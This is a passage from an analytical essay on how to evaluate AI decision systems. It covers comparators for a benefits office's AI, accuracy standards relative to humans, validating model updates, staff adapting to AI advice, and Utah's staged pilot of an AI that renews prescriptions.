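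Suppose the benefits office's AI wrongly refuses 7% of qualifying applicants. The office's best caseworker wrongly refuses 5% and the average one 8%. One district has so few caseworkers that people wait six months for any decision. The AI is worse than the best caseworker, slightly better than the average one and much better than the six-month wait. An office that chose its comparator after seeing these figures could get whichever answer it wanted, so it should choose beforehand.

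The right comparator also depends on what the office is deciding. It should compare the AI with what applicants would otherwise get, which may be the six-month wait, when judging whether a trial would leave them worse off. It should compare the AI with the best service the office could reasonably provide when judging whether to replace caseworkers permanently. MacKay's argument supports this second comparison, since the government may have created the wait by hiring too few people. An AI can easily improve on a six-month wait and still be worse than hiring two more caseworkers. Several Delphi panellists similarly worried that cheap AI could leave poorer patients with a lower tier of care.

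### Should an AI have to be more accurate than a human?

Philosophers have argued for some time about whether to hold AI to a higher standard than people. The debate began with transparency. Some want AI systems to be more open about their reasoning than human decision-makers are, and others want the same openness from both. Mainz and colleagues extend the debate to accuracy and argue that a lower standard is sometimes right, because a cheaper AI frees money for other patients and a faster one may catch a deadly disease earlier than any human could.

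They don't think every saving justifies a loss of accuracy. The money saved must do more good elsewhere than the extra errors do harm, and even that may not be enough. Many people would object to missing a few more stomach cancers so that far more broken ankles could heal slightly better. The argument from speed is stronger, because the earlier diagnosis may go to the same patient who risks the error.

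The best argument for a higher standard is that an AI repeats its mistakes, a risk that Sullivan also raises. If one caseworker in ten misapplies the rules on self-employment, about a tenth of self-employed applicants suffer and a colleague may notice, but if the AI misapplies them, all of those applicants suffer. But as Slotkin argued about cars, one update can correct the AI for everybody. Repetition is a good reason to demand more evidence, especially about particular groups, before using an AI widely, but a weaker reason to demand a lower overall error rate.

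Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu make a similar argument in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, using the example of a chatbot that explains an operation to patients and seeks their consent. They argue that it would be unreasonable to expect perfection from the chatbot, because what human clinicians tell patients is not always accurate or unbiased either. They assess each harm by its probability, its severity and how uncertain those estimates are. Hospitals could use a low-risk system with little more than monitoring, while a high-risk one would count as experimental and need stricter oversight and approval from a research ethics committee. A poorly understood AI would therefore face more scrutiny than a well-understood one with the same estimated error rate.

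### When the model changes

A trial tests one version of an AI, and the vendor may be selling another by the time the results appear. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as its leading model before the results of the Kenyan trial came out. If every update required a new trial, no result would stay useful for long, but without any such requirement a company could win approval with one model and sell a different one.

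Sullivan proposes that ethics reviewers specify which changes require new validation, new information for participants, further checks on particular groups or independent review. Medical device regulators have started to do something similar by letting manufacturers describe planned changes, and how they will test them, in advance.

The benefits office could base such a rule on how many decisions change when it runs each new version on the files from its trial. If a new version decides differently for 0.3% of qualifying applicants, its rate of wrongful refusals on those files can differ from the tested version's by at most 0.3 percentage points. In the office's non-inferiority trial, with 5,000 qualifying applicants in each arm, the confidence interval extended to 1.6 points worse than the caseworkers. Adding 0.3 gives 1.9, which is within the 2-point margin, so the office could accept the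 update without a new trial. If 3% of decisions changed, the total could exceed the margin, and the panel of senior caseworkers would have to re-examine the 150 files concerned.

The office should compare each new version with the one it tested in the trial, not with the previous one, so that small losses don't accumulate unnoticed. This method may be less reliable if next year's applications differ from those in the trial, and it works only when the AI decides alone. When an AI advises, the result also depends on how staff react to the new version, which the office can't learn from old files.

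Staff may change how they use a model even when the model stays the same. A caseworker may check every recommendation in her first week and accept them all by her tenth, or she may start to ignore the warnings. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people adapt to repeated use.

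Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people have the algorithm throughout, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. Comparing long-time users with first-time users shows the effect of habit. Comparing people who have just lost the algorithm with people who never had it shows whether the first group's skills have faded. The design assumes that the algorithm doesn't change during the trial, so a vendor's update would make it hard to separate changes in the staff from changes in the model.

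### Utah's staged release

An agency can also release an AI in stages, removing human checks as evidence builds up. Utah is doing this with an AI from the startup Doctronic that renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Patients answer questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and the AI can then renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must refer complicated cases to a doctor.

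Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy approved the 12-month pilot. Legislators created the office in 2024 and let it waive rules temporarily so that companies can test AI. It signed the agreement in October 2025, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, and announced it in January 2026. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

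The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the pilot's three phases. In phase one, a doctor must approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, doctors review the AI's decisions soon afterwards. In phase three, they check only a random sample, which Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts at about 10%. Accounts differ on the size of the earlier phases. Healthesystems reports 250 patients for phase one and the next 1,000 for phase two, while Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug.

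The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and it reminded the board that its role was advisory. The state also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it had adopted many of their suggestions.

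The American College of Physicians also objected, arguing that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse, and that agreement between the AI and reviewing doctors does not by itself show that the AI is safe without their review. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford thinks the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if the AI's errors injure patients.

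Before the pilot, Doctronic said that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, for every 250 requests, the AI would recommend 180 renewals and doctors would disagree with about 16 of them. The 99% and 91% figures may measure different tasks, but the gap between them shows why a regulator shouldn't rely on a developer's earlier tests. The reviewing doctors work for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review.

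About three months into the pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and the doctors as at most a minor-to-moderate risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases.

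Staging is much better than giving everyone the AI at once, because it limits the harm the AI can do while little is known about it. It is less good at settling a disagreement. By Freedman's standard, the dispute between the state and its medical board is a reason to run a trial, but the pilot has no control group. Phase one measures how often the AI agrees with Doctronic's doctors, but not how either compares with an ordinary clinic. For some patients, the alternative to the AI is worse than an ordinary clinic. Medical Economics (2026) describes someone who runs out of blood pressure pills, can't get an appointment for three weeks and has to skip doses.

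Utah has had to choose a comparator. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the AI should have access to a patient's records from an in-person doctor. It weighed the advantages against the information that American clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. This compares the AI with ordinary practice rather than best practice, which is reasonable for judging whether patients are worse off than now. The comparison would be more convincing if the pilot also measured how patients fare under ordinary practice.

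Phase two will also reveal little about rare harms. If none of 1,000 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Phase one adds little evidence about them, because its doctors can stop a dangerous renewal before it reaches the patient.

Utah could add a control group fairly easily. It could randomly assign willing patients to the AI, to a doctor who answers through the same website, or to their usual clinic, and count emergency visits and days without medication. The group with a doctor on the website is important because the benefit might come from quick access at any hour, which a human could also provide. Patients assigned to their usual clinic would be no worse off than they are now.

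Instead, the state has expanded the programme. In October 2026 it approved an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Two other companies, Legion and August AI, also have pilots. The health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). If AI prescribing becomes routine, Utah will find it harder to recruit a control group whose prescriptions only humans handle.
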